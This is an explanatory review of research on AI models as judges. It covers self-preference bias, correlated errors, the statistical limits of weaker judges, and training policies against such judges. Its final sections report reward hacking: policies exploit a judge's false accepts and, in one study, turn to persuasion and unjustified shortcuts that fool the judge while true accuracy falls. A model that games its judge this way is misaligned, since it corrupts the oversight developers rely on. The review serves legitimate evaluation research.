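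In the four most surprising results, all from the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than other models' inferior summaries, the opposite of the 2024 finding. But the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Each substitute could have been worse than the summary it was compared with and still better than GPT-4's.

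The same weakness could work in the other direction for strong judges. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, so a strong judge's own wrong answer may be more convincing than the average substitute. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by taking substitutes only from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. They report that their conclusions held, but for the three judges with the largest excess, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, the average excess fell from 9.6 points to 4.6. Each of those estimates could easily be off by several points, so it isn't clear how much of the fall is real. Even so, some of the remaining self-preference may come from better-written mistakes.

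On open-ended tasks, it is also unclear which answer was really worse. For these tasks, Roytburg and colleagues reused data from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), in which three other language models decided which answer was worse by majority vote. The excess was significant in all six results for translation and truthfulness. But a judge whose standards for a good translation differ from those of the three models will look biased, even if its standards are no worse.

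They also measured how unsure the judges were, using the entropy of each vote, which is highest at 50:50 and zero at 100:0. Judges that were unsure about their own wrong answers were about equally unsure about the substitutes (a correlation of 0.85). That fits the idea that most of the uncertainty comes from difficulty rather than authorship.

### Does written reasoning reduce the bias?

Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. Models trained to reason at length did so even less often. Roytburg and colleagues tested ordinary step-by-step reasoning with their control and found limited and inconsistent evidence of improvement.

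Their figures support Chen and colleagues more than that description suggests. The table averages the results for the five judges they tested both ways:

| Task | Vote for own wrong answer: no reasoning | With reasoning | Excess: no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 38% | 37% | 2.1 points | 8.5 points |
| Knowledge | 56% | 60% | 12.8 points | 2.7 points |
| Programming | 31% | 29% | 4.8 points | 2.1 points |

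On the knowledge questions, reasoning made the judges slightly more likely to choose their own wrong answers, but it increased their likelihood of choosing other models' wrong answers by more. The excess of the first over the second therefore fell for all five judges, making them less partial but no more accurate. In mathematics the excess grew, mostly because of two Qwen models. That increase could be chance, because the mathematics results without reasoning include only 29 examples for Qwen2.5-7B and 28 for Qwen2.5-14B. Roytburg and colleagues did not test the models trained to reason at length, which had improved the most in the earlier study.

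### Familiar wording

What survives the control could still come from something other than recognition, such as a liking for familiar text. A common measure of familiarity is perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a model. A model gives a probability, *p*, to each successive token of a text, and for a text of *n* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A lower perplexity means the model would have been more likely to write the text itself.

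Wataoka and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human ones at different levels of perplexity. Most judges favoured the answer with the lower perplexity, and four of the original six did so more strongly than people. At the same difference in perplexity, most judges treated their own answers much like other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference is a preference for familiar text, since a model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it. They also suggest that text with high perplexity may come from subjects the judge doesn't fully understand, in which case unfamiliarity and inability would be hard to tell apart.

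The evidence is incomplete because perplexity figures were not available for GPT-4, the judge that showed the most bias. Favouring familiar, low-perplexity text also doesn't always produce self-preference. An early open model, oasst-pythia-12b, was one of the four judges that most favoured such text, yet it tended to undervalue its own answers.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explain their choices. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. Replacing just two words of the judge's own explanation with synonyms made the judge worse at identifying its answer and less likely to choose that answer when it was wrong. The swaps had much less effect when the judge was comparing two other models' answers, so they probably hadn't just made the explanations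 worse.

Next, the researchers had each judge paraphrase the other model's explanation, so that both explanations were in the judge's style. The judges then chose their own wrong answers more often and became better at identifying them, although the change should have weakened the bias further. Mahbub and Feng infer that when the answers no longer differ in style, the judge picks the one it agrees with.

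If that is right, it also casts doubt on how researchers measure recognition. A judge asked which answer it wrote may just name the one it agrees with. Recognition and preference would then correlate, as they did here (0.63), without either causing the other.

In a final test, the judge's wrong option came with an explanation by the other model, and the other model's correct option came with an explanation by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, and the two weaker judges became less likely to. Mahbub and Feng see the stronger judges' shift as a preference for their own writing that can outweigh their opinion. But stronger models may write more persuasive explanations. That would also explain the weaker judges' shift, because the explanations they moved towards were often by stronger models.

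The study provides little evidence about answers a judge cannot check. The researchers discarded every verdict that changed when they swapped the order of the answers, and those verdicts are the most likely to have been guesses. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to three judges on the same reading questions, and only Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own answers, by 6.5 points.

### Similar mistakes

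If judges favour answers like their own, they should also favour other models that think as they do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of how alike two models are. Two good models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from their accuracy alone:

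*κ*ₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. Expected agreement treats the models as independent. If they give the correct option average probabilities of *p*₁ and *p*₂, and every question has *k* options, it is

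*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*k* − 1).

For two models that average 0.6 on questions with ten options, the agreement expected by chance is 0.36 + 0.16/9, or about 0.38. If they agree 55% of the time, *κ*ₚ is 0.17/0.62, or about 0.28. A *κ*ₚ of zero means they agree no more than expected by chance.

Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without reference answers. The researchers measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

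Much of that correlation could arise because the judges were fairly capable, so models similar to them were also more accurate. To control for this, Goel and colleagues removed the part of both the judge's scores and the similarity measure that a model's accuracy could predict, then correlated what was left. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but stayed significant for all nine judges. This adjustment relies on multiple-choice accuracy, which may differ from a model's accuracy in free text. Goel and colleagues also note that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher scores.

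A judge could favour similar models without accepting any shared mistakes. If it rejects correct answers to questions it can't solve, as judges that solve the question first do, it will score a model that gets the same questions right as it does above an equally accurate model that gets different questions right. The average scores combine this effect with the acceptance of shared mistakes. Reporting the scores for correct and wrong answers separately would show how much each effect contributes.

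Shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, nearly twice the one-third expected if wrong choices were random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Errors in the answer key may contribute, because when the key is wrong, good models that agree on the right answer are counted as making the same mistake.

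This weakens the protection from having a judge solve the question first. If a judge that solves 60% of questions shares 60% of its mistakes with the policy, it accepts about 24% of wrong answers to four-option questions, rather than the 13% calculated earlier for evenly spread mistakes. It accepts more if both tend to fail on the same questions. Kim and colleagues also used each judge's own choices as the answer key, much as a solve-first judge does. This generally overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

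Judges also make similar mistakes when grading. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and a higher correlation among the most accurate judges. A second judge from another company is therefore less independent than it appears.

### Newer models and medical answers

Most of these judges date from 2023 to 2025. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer models. Each answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in the course of their work, then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. The researchers compared the place a judge gave its own answer with the average place the other seven judges gave that same answer. The first two columns below follow from figures in the paper:

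| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place others gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

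All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.5 and 0.6 places. The differences between judges are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time, but the other judges ranked them second on average, so its figure could hardly have been higher.

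Poor judgement alone could explain the small differences for the two Qwen models. A judge that ranked at random would put every answer in fourth or fifth place on average, which would move a seventh-place answer up. One could test this by checking whether the Qwen judges were equally generous to other weak answers, as in Roytburg and colleagues' control. Random ranking can't explain the other results, because it would have moved Claude Opus 5's answers down and could not have put GPT-5.6 Sol's near the top.

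For 200 of the questions, the researchers showed the judges who had written each answer, and the judges' average preference for their own answers fell slightly, by 0.09 places. If judges favoured themselves because they recognized their own work, knowing who wrote each answer should have strengthened the effect, unless the names also prompted them to be fair. Judges also ranked the two answers from their own company's models 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. But that average includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't show how much they favoured the company's other model.

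Comparing verdicts on the same answer controls for differences in quality between answers, but it doesn't show which judge is right. If GPT-5.6 Sol had information about a treatment that the other seven lacked, it would answer correctly, rank its own answer first and look biased. The doctors' own review is still incomplete, so Ansari and colleagues can't say how much of the preference was deserved.

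### Answers the judge could have produced

"The judge could have produced this answer" can mean that the wording is familiar to the judge, that the answer reaches the same conclusion as the judge, or that the judge can also solve the problem. The evidence differs for each meaning.

Familiar wording probably matters, at least for some judges. Changing just two words weakened self-preference, and judges tended to give higher ratings to text with low perplexity, whoever had written it. But familiarity may have little effect on questions with known answers, where the larger judges' excess self-preference partly reflects how convincing their mistakes were.

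The evidence that judges favour answers that share their conclusion is weaker than the correlation with similar models suggests. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their control using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. If judges were matching conclusions, they should have favoured these substitutes nearly as much as their own answers, and the excess preference for their own answers should have shrunk. For Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, that excess averaged 11.0 points, compared with 9.6 for all substitutes. For all 11 judges together, it was close to zero either way. So these judges did not generally favour wrong answers that agreed with theirs. The comparison is rough, because it covers different questions and the full set of substitutes already includes some with the same wrong answer.

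These judges gave their verdicts immediately, so they had no answer of their own to compare with the one they were judging. GPT-4o had worked out its own answer when it rejected the correct solution to the puzzle about coloured balls, and a judge told to solve the problem first always does. A judge's tendency to favour answers that match its own may therefore depend more on how the developer sets it up than on any preference for its own conclusions.

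The third sense, answers to problems that the judge can also solve, has the strongest support. Without a reference answer, judges are generally less accurate on questions they can't solve, and Roytburg and colleagues show that most of this inaccuracy does not depend on who wrote the answer. Replacing the judge's own answer with another model's changed the vote by about 5 points on average, but the judges still gave about a third of their vote to the worse answer. Preventing a judge from grading its own answers therefore removes only the smaller of these two problems.

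## Measuring models that are better than the judge

Evaluators of a new model have to rely on existing judges, and if the new model is the best so far, all of those judges are weaker. The new model is better because it correctly answers questions that older models get wrong, and older models are least reliable as judges on those questions.

In the worst case, the better model gets the lower score. Suppose a judge can answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge also gets wrong all 15 questions that A gets wrong, and two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so it marks A's mistakes as correct. It also marks A's five extra correct answers as wrong. A therefore scores 95 instead of 85, and B scores 85 instead of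 95. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that the ranking always reverses when questions have two options and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does.

Llama 3 70B correctly answers 79% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the key to grade the ten best models on a 2024 leaderboard, the ranking came out badly scrambled. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong option at random, left the ranking almost intact. Its errors affected every model's score about equally, whereas Llama's errors probably raised the scores of models that made the same mistakes.

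### Correcting the judge with a few true labels

An evaluator who can pay experts to mark some of the answers can estimate how far off the judge is. In prediction-powered inference, the judge marks a large number of answers, and both the judge and the experts mark a small random sample. Let *v* be the judge's verdict on an answer and *t* the experts' verdict, or true label, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. If *N* answers have only the judge's verdict and *n* have both, the estimate of the model's accuracy is

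(1/*N*) Σ *v* + (1/*n*) Σ (*t* − *v*).

The first term is the judge's raw score for the model, and the second is the average amount by which the judge was too harsh on the sample. This correction must be calculated separately for each model, unlike a severity correction, which applies one number to everything a judge marks.

Here is an invented sample of 200 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
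|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, according to experts | 128 | 32 | 160 |
| Wrong, according to experts | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The experts accepted 80% of the sample and the judge accepted 68%, so the judge's acceptance rate was 12 points too low. If the judge accepted 70% of 10,000 other answers, adding those 12 points gives a corrected estimate of 82%.

That estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is, but it is less precise than using the experts' 200 labels alone. Those labels would give 80% with a standard error of 2.8 points, while the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points. The judge and the experts disagreed on 40 of the 200 answers, and those disagreements add more noise than the 10,000 extra verdicts remove.

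The evaluator can fix this by relying less on the judge. The same estimate is the experts' 80% plus the difference between the judge's score on the other answers (70%) and on the sample (68%). The judge's verdicts suggest that the sample contained slightly more wrong answers than usual, so the estimate goes up by two points. The evaluator can multiply this adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1 without biasing the estimate. The best weight here is about 0.43, which gives 80.9% with a standard error of 2.4 points. Without the judge, the evaluator would need about 270 labels instead of 200 to get that precision.

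A different correction starts from the judge's two acceptance rates, *H* for correct answers and *F* for wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating accuracy as

(acceptance rate − *F*) / (*H* − *F*),

which is (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 83%, in the example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, worked out when the prediction-powered method is more precise. The attraction of Lee and colleagues' formula is that an evaluator could measure *H* and *F* once and reuse them for the next model, even if that model is much more accurate.

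This works only if *H* and *F* stay the same from one model to the next, and a capability gap makes that doubtful. A better model's correct answers include more that the judge couldn't have produced, and Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a shared correction made a judge's error worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same *H* and *F* widened this false deficit to 33 points. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones (*H* − *F* was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen), and the formula divides by *H* − *F*, which magnifies errors. Separate prediction-powered corrections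 for each model put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the true margin.

### Why the saving stops at a factor of two

Even with a separate correction for each model, there is a limit to what a judge can contribute. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, no unbiased method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. More verdicts from the judge don't help. (The theorem assumes that the verdicts are right at least half the time and that the evaluator picks the sample at random.)

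The proof has two parts. Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased method working only from the verdicts and labels can beat the weighted correction described above. With unlimited verdicts, that correction makes each true label worth

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. *ρ*² is the share of the variation in the true labels that the verdicts account for. Cheap verdicts can remove that part of the uncertainty, but only true labels can reduce the rest.

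The other part shows that *ρ*² can't exceed one-half. Dorner and colleagues prove this with calculus, but a shorter argument, close to one in their appendix, makes it easier to see where the two comes from.

Let *b* be the model's accuracy. Without a judge, the true labels have a variance of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.16 in the example. With a judge, the relevant variance is the variance among answers that got the same verdict, which is *r*(1 − *r*) if a share *r* of them is correct. In the example, *r* is 128/136 for accepted answers and 32/64 for rejected ones, and the variance averaged over all answers is about 0.118. Dividing 0.16 by 0.118 gives a gain of 1.36.

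How small this remaining variance can get depends on how well someone who sees only the judge's verdicts could guess which answers are correct. They would be wrong at least 1 − *b* of the time if they followed the judge, since the judge is no more accurate than the model, and exactly 1 − *b* of the time if they always guessed "correct". Always guessing "wrong" or always contradicting the judge does no better. So no use of the verdicts brings the error rate below 1 − *b*.

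Among answers with the same verdict, the best guess is wrong for a share equal to *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is smaller. The larger of the two is at least one-half, so their product, *r*(1 − *r*), is at least half the smaller one. The average remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − *b*)/2, and the gain is at most

*b*(1 − *b*) / [(1 − *b*)/2] = 2*b*.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the gain can't exceed two. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 1.6. The gain approaches two only when the model and the judge are both nearly perfect and the judge never accepts a wrong answer.

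The gain can also be far smaller. For models A and B at the start of this section, the judge's verdicts would make each true label worth only about 1.01 labels. Dorner and colleagues show that the gain never exceeds 1.125 when, as here, the questions have two options and the model correctly answers every question the judge gets right.

The theorem holds at any rate of agreement with experts, including the high rates that developers often cite to defend a judge. A judge that accepted nearly every answer from a model that is 95% accurate would agree with experts about 95% of the time, yet do almost nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If a judge's mistakes all favour one model and all count against another, it can rank the two in the wrong order even when it agrees with experts 95% of the time and the models' accuracies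 are almost ten percentage points apart.

The limit rises when the judge is better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label can be worth up to four labels. For each label to be worth ten, the judge must make no more than a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

### Savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for real judges. On MMLU, it was often well below two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model. It exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On the chatbot questions of MT-Bench, the gain from GPT-4's verdicts came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the probability that a judge gave to each answer, instead of a yes or no, helped a little, but the gain stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

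Those tests used judges from 2023 and 2024, but better judges don't remove the limit, because the models they evaluate improve too. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including the more recent Claude Opus 4.6, on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. With all seven, the correction failed to give a more precise result than averaging the same number of human votes, though Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. Their formula has no weight that lets the evaluator fall back on the human labels when the judge is poor. On another set of chatbot comparisons, the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help.

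Adding more judges helps less when they make similar errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the errors of a nine-judge panel were so similar that the panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Larger savings are possible when the evaluator changes the question or has better information:

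- Labelling the most informative answers instead of a random sample saves some work. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a smaller model to choose them and needed 144 labels instead of 200 on one benchmark.
- Several signals together may predict correctness much better than one verdict. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combined judges' scores with evidence such as comparisons with other models, and report gains of 2.7 to 11 times. Gains that large require signals that are right more often than the model is, so they don't contradict the theorem.
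- If the aim is only to check that an update hasn't made a model worse, experts can skip every question on which the old and new versions agree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) calculates that this can cut the number of labels several-fold, or more than a thousandfold when the versions rarely differ. It doesn't need a judge at all.

### Predicting ability from easy questions

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) seems at first to contradict all this, because older models judged newer ones well. The paper covers saturated benchmarks, where the best models all score close to 100% and the scores no longer separate them. The researchers asked whether the way a model solves easy problems reveals how it would do on hard ones.

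The researchers used models released in one half-year as references and tried to predict the ability of models released in the next. They counted a question as easy if the three strongest reference models had all answered it correctly. One of those three then served as the judge. It was shown two correct solutions to the same easy question, written by different models, and had to choose the one from the more capable model. The judge saw each pair in both orders. The researchers measured the newer models' actual ability on the harder questions, which have answer keys, using a relative of the Rasch model.

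Comparisons between reference models, whose abilities were known, showed how strongly the judge's choices reflected differences in ability. The researchers assumed that

log-odds of choosing model 1 over model 2 = *k* × (ability of model 1 − ability of model 2)

and estimated *k* from those pairs. Suppose *k* is 1.5, and the judge prefers a new model to a reference model of ability 1.0 in 75% of comparisons. The log-odds are 1.1, so the new model's estimated ability is 1.0 + 1.1/1.5, or about 1.7. The full method averages such estimates over references and benchmarks and pulls the result towards the references' average.

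Across 16 new models and four subjects, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the references. Switching between the three judges changed the error by a median of 0.30, much less than the typical distance to the baseline. The errors did not grow when a new model was further ahead of the best reference. However, the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than the previous half-year's. A baseline that assumed steady progress would have been harder to beat.

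One published example shows how little competence a judge needs to pick the stronger model. The question asked for the possible energies of a simple quantum system, and both models got it right. The small gpt-oss-20b recalled the result as "classic", while the much stronger GLM-5.2 derived it. The judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, chose GLM-5.2 whichever answer came first and praised its rigour, but missed a false statement about the sum of two squares in the derivation.

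That is why both results can hold. The theorem covers deciding which answers are correct when the judge is no more reliable than the model on the questions. Here the judge could usually answer the questions itself, and it only compared solutions already known to be correct. Its preference for fuller derivations need not be fair to be useful for ranking models, as long as stronger models tend to write fuller derivations more often.

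The theorem also applies only to estimates that are right on average for every model, which the saturation method doesn't guarantee. The method assumes that ability and the judge's preferences are related in the same way for new models as for old ones, and nobody can check that without true labels for the new models' answers to hard questions. The assumption failed for the models from early 2025, the first group in the study to include models trained to reason at length. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the reasoning models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, more than the whole range of ability among the reference models. Adding more questions doesn't fix this error, and in at least one case it made the predictions worse.

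The predictions are also rough. In coding, where the method worked best, the eight models from early 2026 spanned about one unit of ability, and the typical error was about a third of a unit. That is enough to tell the strongest models from the weakest, but not to rank models of similar ability or to state what share of hard problems a model would solve. The method's improvement on the baseline was statistically clear in coding and cybersecurity but not in mathematics or science. It can give an early indication that a new model is much more capable than its predecessors, but measuring the new model's accuracy still requires true labels.

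### What to report about a judge

An evaluator who publishes scores from a judge should also publish the judge's own solve rate on the same questions. Without it, readers can't tell whether the evaluated model is better than the judge, and therefore whether the factor-of-two limit applies. This takes little extra work, because an expert who has worked out the right answer to mark the model can use it to mark the judge too.

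The evaluator should then give the false-accept and false-reject rates separately for questions the judge can and can't solve. Suppose a judge rejects 5% of correct answers to questions it can solve and 60% of correct answers to those it can't. If 10% of an old model's correct answers are to questions the judge can't solve, the judge's overall false-reject rate for that model is 10.5%. If the share is 30% for a new model, the rate is 21.5%. Someone who assumed the 10.5% rate also applied to the new model would underrate it. The separate rates would reveal the problem and be more likely to carry over from one model to the next, though stronger models' subtler mistakes could still change them.

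*Do Before You Judge* (2025) already divides its results by whether the judge knew the answer, as Krumdick and colleagues did.

Dividing the labels four ways leaves few in each group. With 30 labelled answers in a group, an observed error rate of 50% could easily be off by 18 percentage points in either direction. Each rate should therefore come with a confidence interval and the number of answers behind it. It also makes sense to have experts mark extra answers to the questions the judge can't solve. The evaluator then has to weight each group by its true share when combining the error rates.

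Fiedler also advises that anyone reporting corrected scores should name the correction, give *H*, *F* and *H* − *F* for each model, and state whether the models share a correction. If *H* − *F* is small, or differs clearly between two models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim about which is better rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

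## What happens when a policy is trained against a judge weaker than itself

A wrong verdict distorts a score in an evaluation, and in training it also changes the model that writes the next answers. A policy rewarded for a certain kind of wrong answer will produce more answers of that kind for the judge to grade. Training that raises the judge's acceptance rate without raising true accuracy is called judge exploitation. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the developer wanted.

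### From verdict to training signal

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to the same question and the judge gives each one a reward, such as 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The training program then compares each reward with the average for that question. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, give the usual formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

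Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question, of which five are correct, two are wrong in the same way and one is wrong in another way. These are the advantages under three invented judges:

| Judge | Five correct answers | Two matching wrong answers | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
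| Always right | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts only the two matching wrong answers | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The second judge makes five false rejects, and the policy learns nothing from the question. The third judge makes the same five false rejects and two false accepts, so it trains the policy to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. A judge that compares answers with its own mistaken solution would behave like the third.

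Correct answers earn an average reward of *H* and wrong ones *F*, the two acceptance rates from earlier sections. Gupta and Joshi explain that subtracting the group average leaves a training signal proportional to *H* − *F*. If a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the signal is 60% as strong as it would be with perfect verdicts. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of random errors, the policy still learns whenever *H* − *F* is positive, but more slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero wrong answers come to dominate its output.

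*H* − *F* can be positive on average but negative on some questions. For the pure matcher described at the start, it is 0.55 overall (70% minus 15%) but −0.5 (zero minus 50%) on the 30% of questions the matcher can't solve. If nothing the policy learned on one question carried over to another, training would push it towards the judge's mistakes on all of those questions.

### Errors that a policy can avoid or seek out

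When errors are random, false accepts and false rejects do similar damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the test results used to train a programming model. The best score during training was 0.896 with 50% false rejects and 5% false accepts, and 0.878 with the rates reversed. With both rates at 5%, it was 0.892. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

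A judge tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer, so its errors are rarely random. To study such errors, Egashira and colleagues took a program that checked sums of decimal numbers and altered it to make particular mistakes. Their two policies improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90% when trained with the unaltered program.

In one test, the grading program rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was almost all of them. But one policy learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved, though later than usual. False rejects that depend on how an answer looks will delay training rather than stop it, because the policy can find another way to give the same correct answer.

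The policy can't get around the judge this way when the judge rejects an answer because the judge can't solve the question. If only one answer is correct, the policy has no other correct answer to try. Egashira and colleagues note that when a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the policy gets no useful signal there. With a weaker judge, those could be exactly the questions that the policy answers better than the judge does.

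False accepts did more lasting harm. When the program also accepted answers close to the right one, the policy learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50 almost every answer earned full reward, so the policy had nothing further to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off below the usual 90%. When the program accepted any answer containing a certain word, the result depended on the word. Accuracy again levelled off when the word accompanied ordinary careful working, but fell almost to zero when it accompanied a habit that produced arbitrary numbers.

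The judge's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. The relevant rate is the one after the policy has found the judge's errors. A judge that accepts near misses on only one side of the right answer makes fewer false accepts at first than one that accepts them on both sides, but training against it led to worse results.

One response is to train the policy mainly on the judge's rejections. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that when a model checks its own answers, nearly all the answers it rejects are wrong, but a substantial share of those it accepts are wrong too. This may not hold when the policy is much better than the judge. Suppose the judge rejects 5% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the policy answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, the judge rejects 45 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so most of the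 answers it rejects are correct.

### Copying a weaker supervisor

Researchers at OpenAI had studied a simpler form of the problem in 2023, in which the stronger model copies a weaker one's answers instead of earning rewards. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct labels. They then had it label new examples and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They measured success as

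share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the student achieves with correct labels. A student that only imitated its supervisor would score zero.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. But they recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is itself a form of judging. On that task, students far ahead of their supervisors often improved at first, then got worse as they picked up their supervisors' errors. Larger students nevertheless copied fewer of those errors than smaller ones.

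Later work suggests that the kind of error a supervisor makes matters as well as the number. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that a student repeats the supervisor's mistakes where the two models' internal representations of the examples overlap, and can filter out the rest. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student has an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. An accurate supervisor may therefore be a worse teacher than a less accurate one whose mistakes the student can't easily learn.

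Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that strong students overfit to wrong labels in mathematics. They also report that filtering out these labels alone doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can leave a poorer set of questions and a student that does badly on hard ones.

A policy trained on a judge's verdicts writes the answers itself, so it can produce more and more answers that the judge misgrades, whereas a student that copies a supervisor's labels encounters only the errors that happen to be in those labels.

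### A judge that solves two-thirds of the problems

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition mathematics in August 2026. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The judge could solve 65.6% of the training problems and 66.7% of a separate test set. The policy started slightly below the judge's accuracy and soon passed it. The researchers chose this setup because they expect developers to use existing models to judge the next generation.

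The judge read each problem and the policy's written solution, without a reference answer, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

When the judge's votes were the reward, accuracy on the test problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. Kenton and colleagues measure this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the same as the *ρ* of the previous section. The later solutions relied on persuasion and unjustified shortcuts. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, which suggests that it was doing less of the mathematics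 itself.

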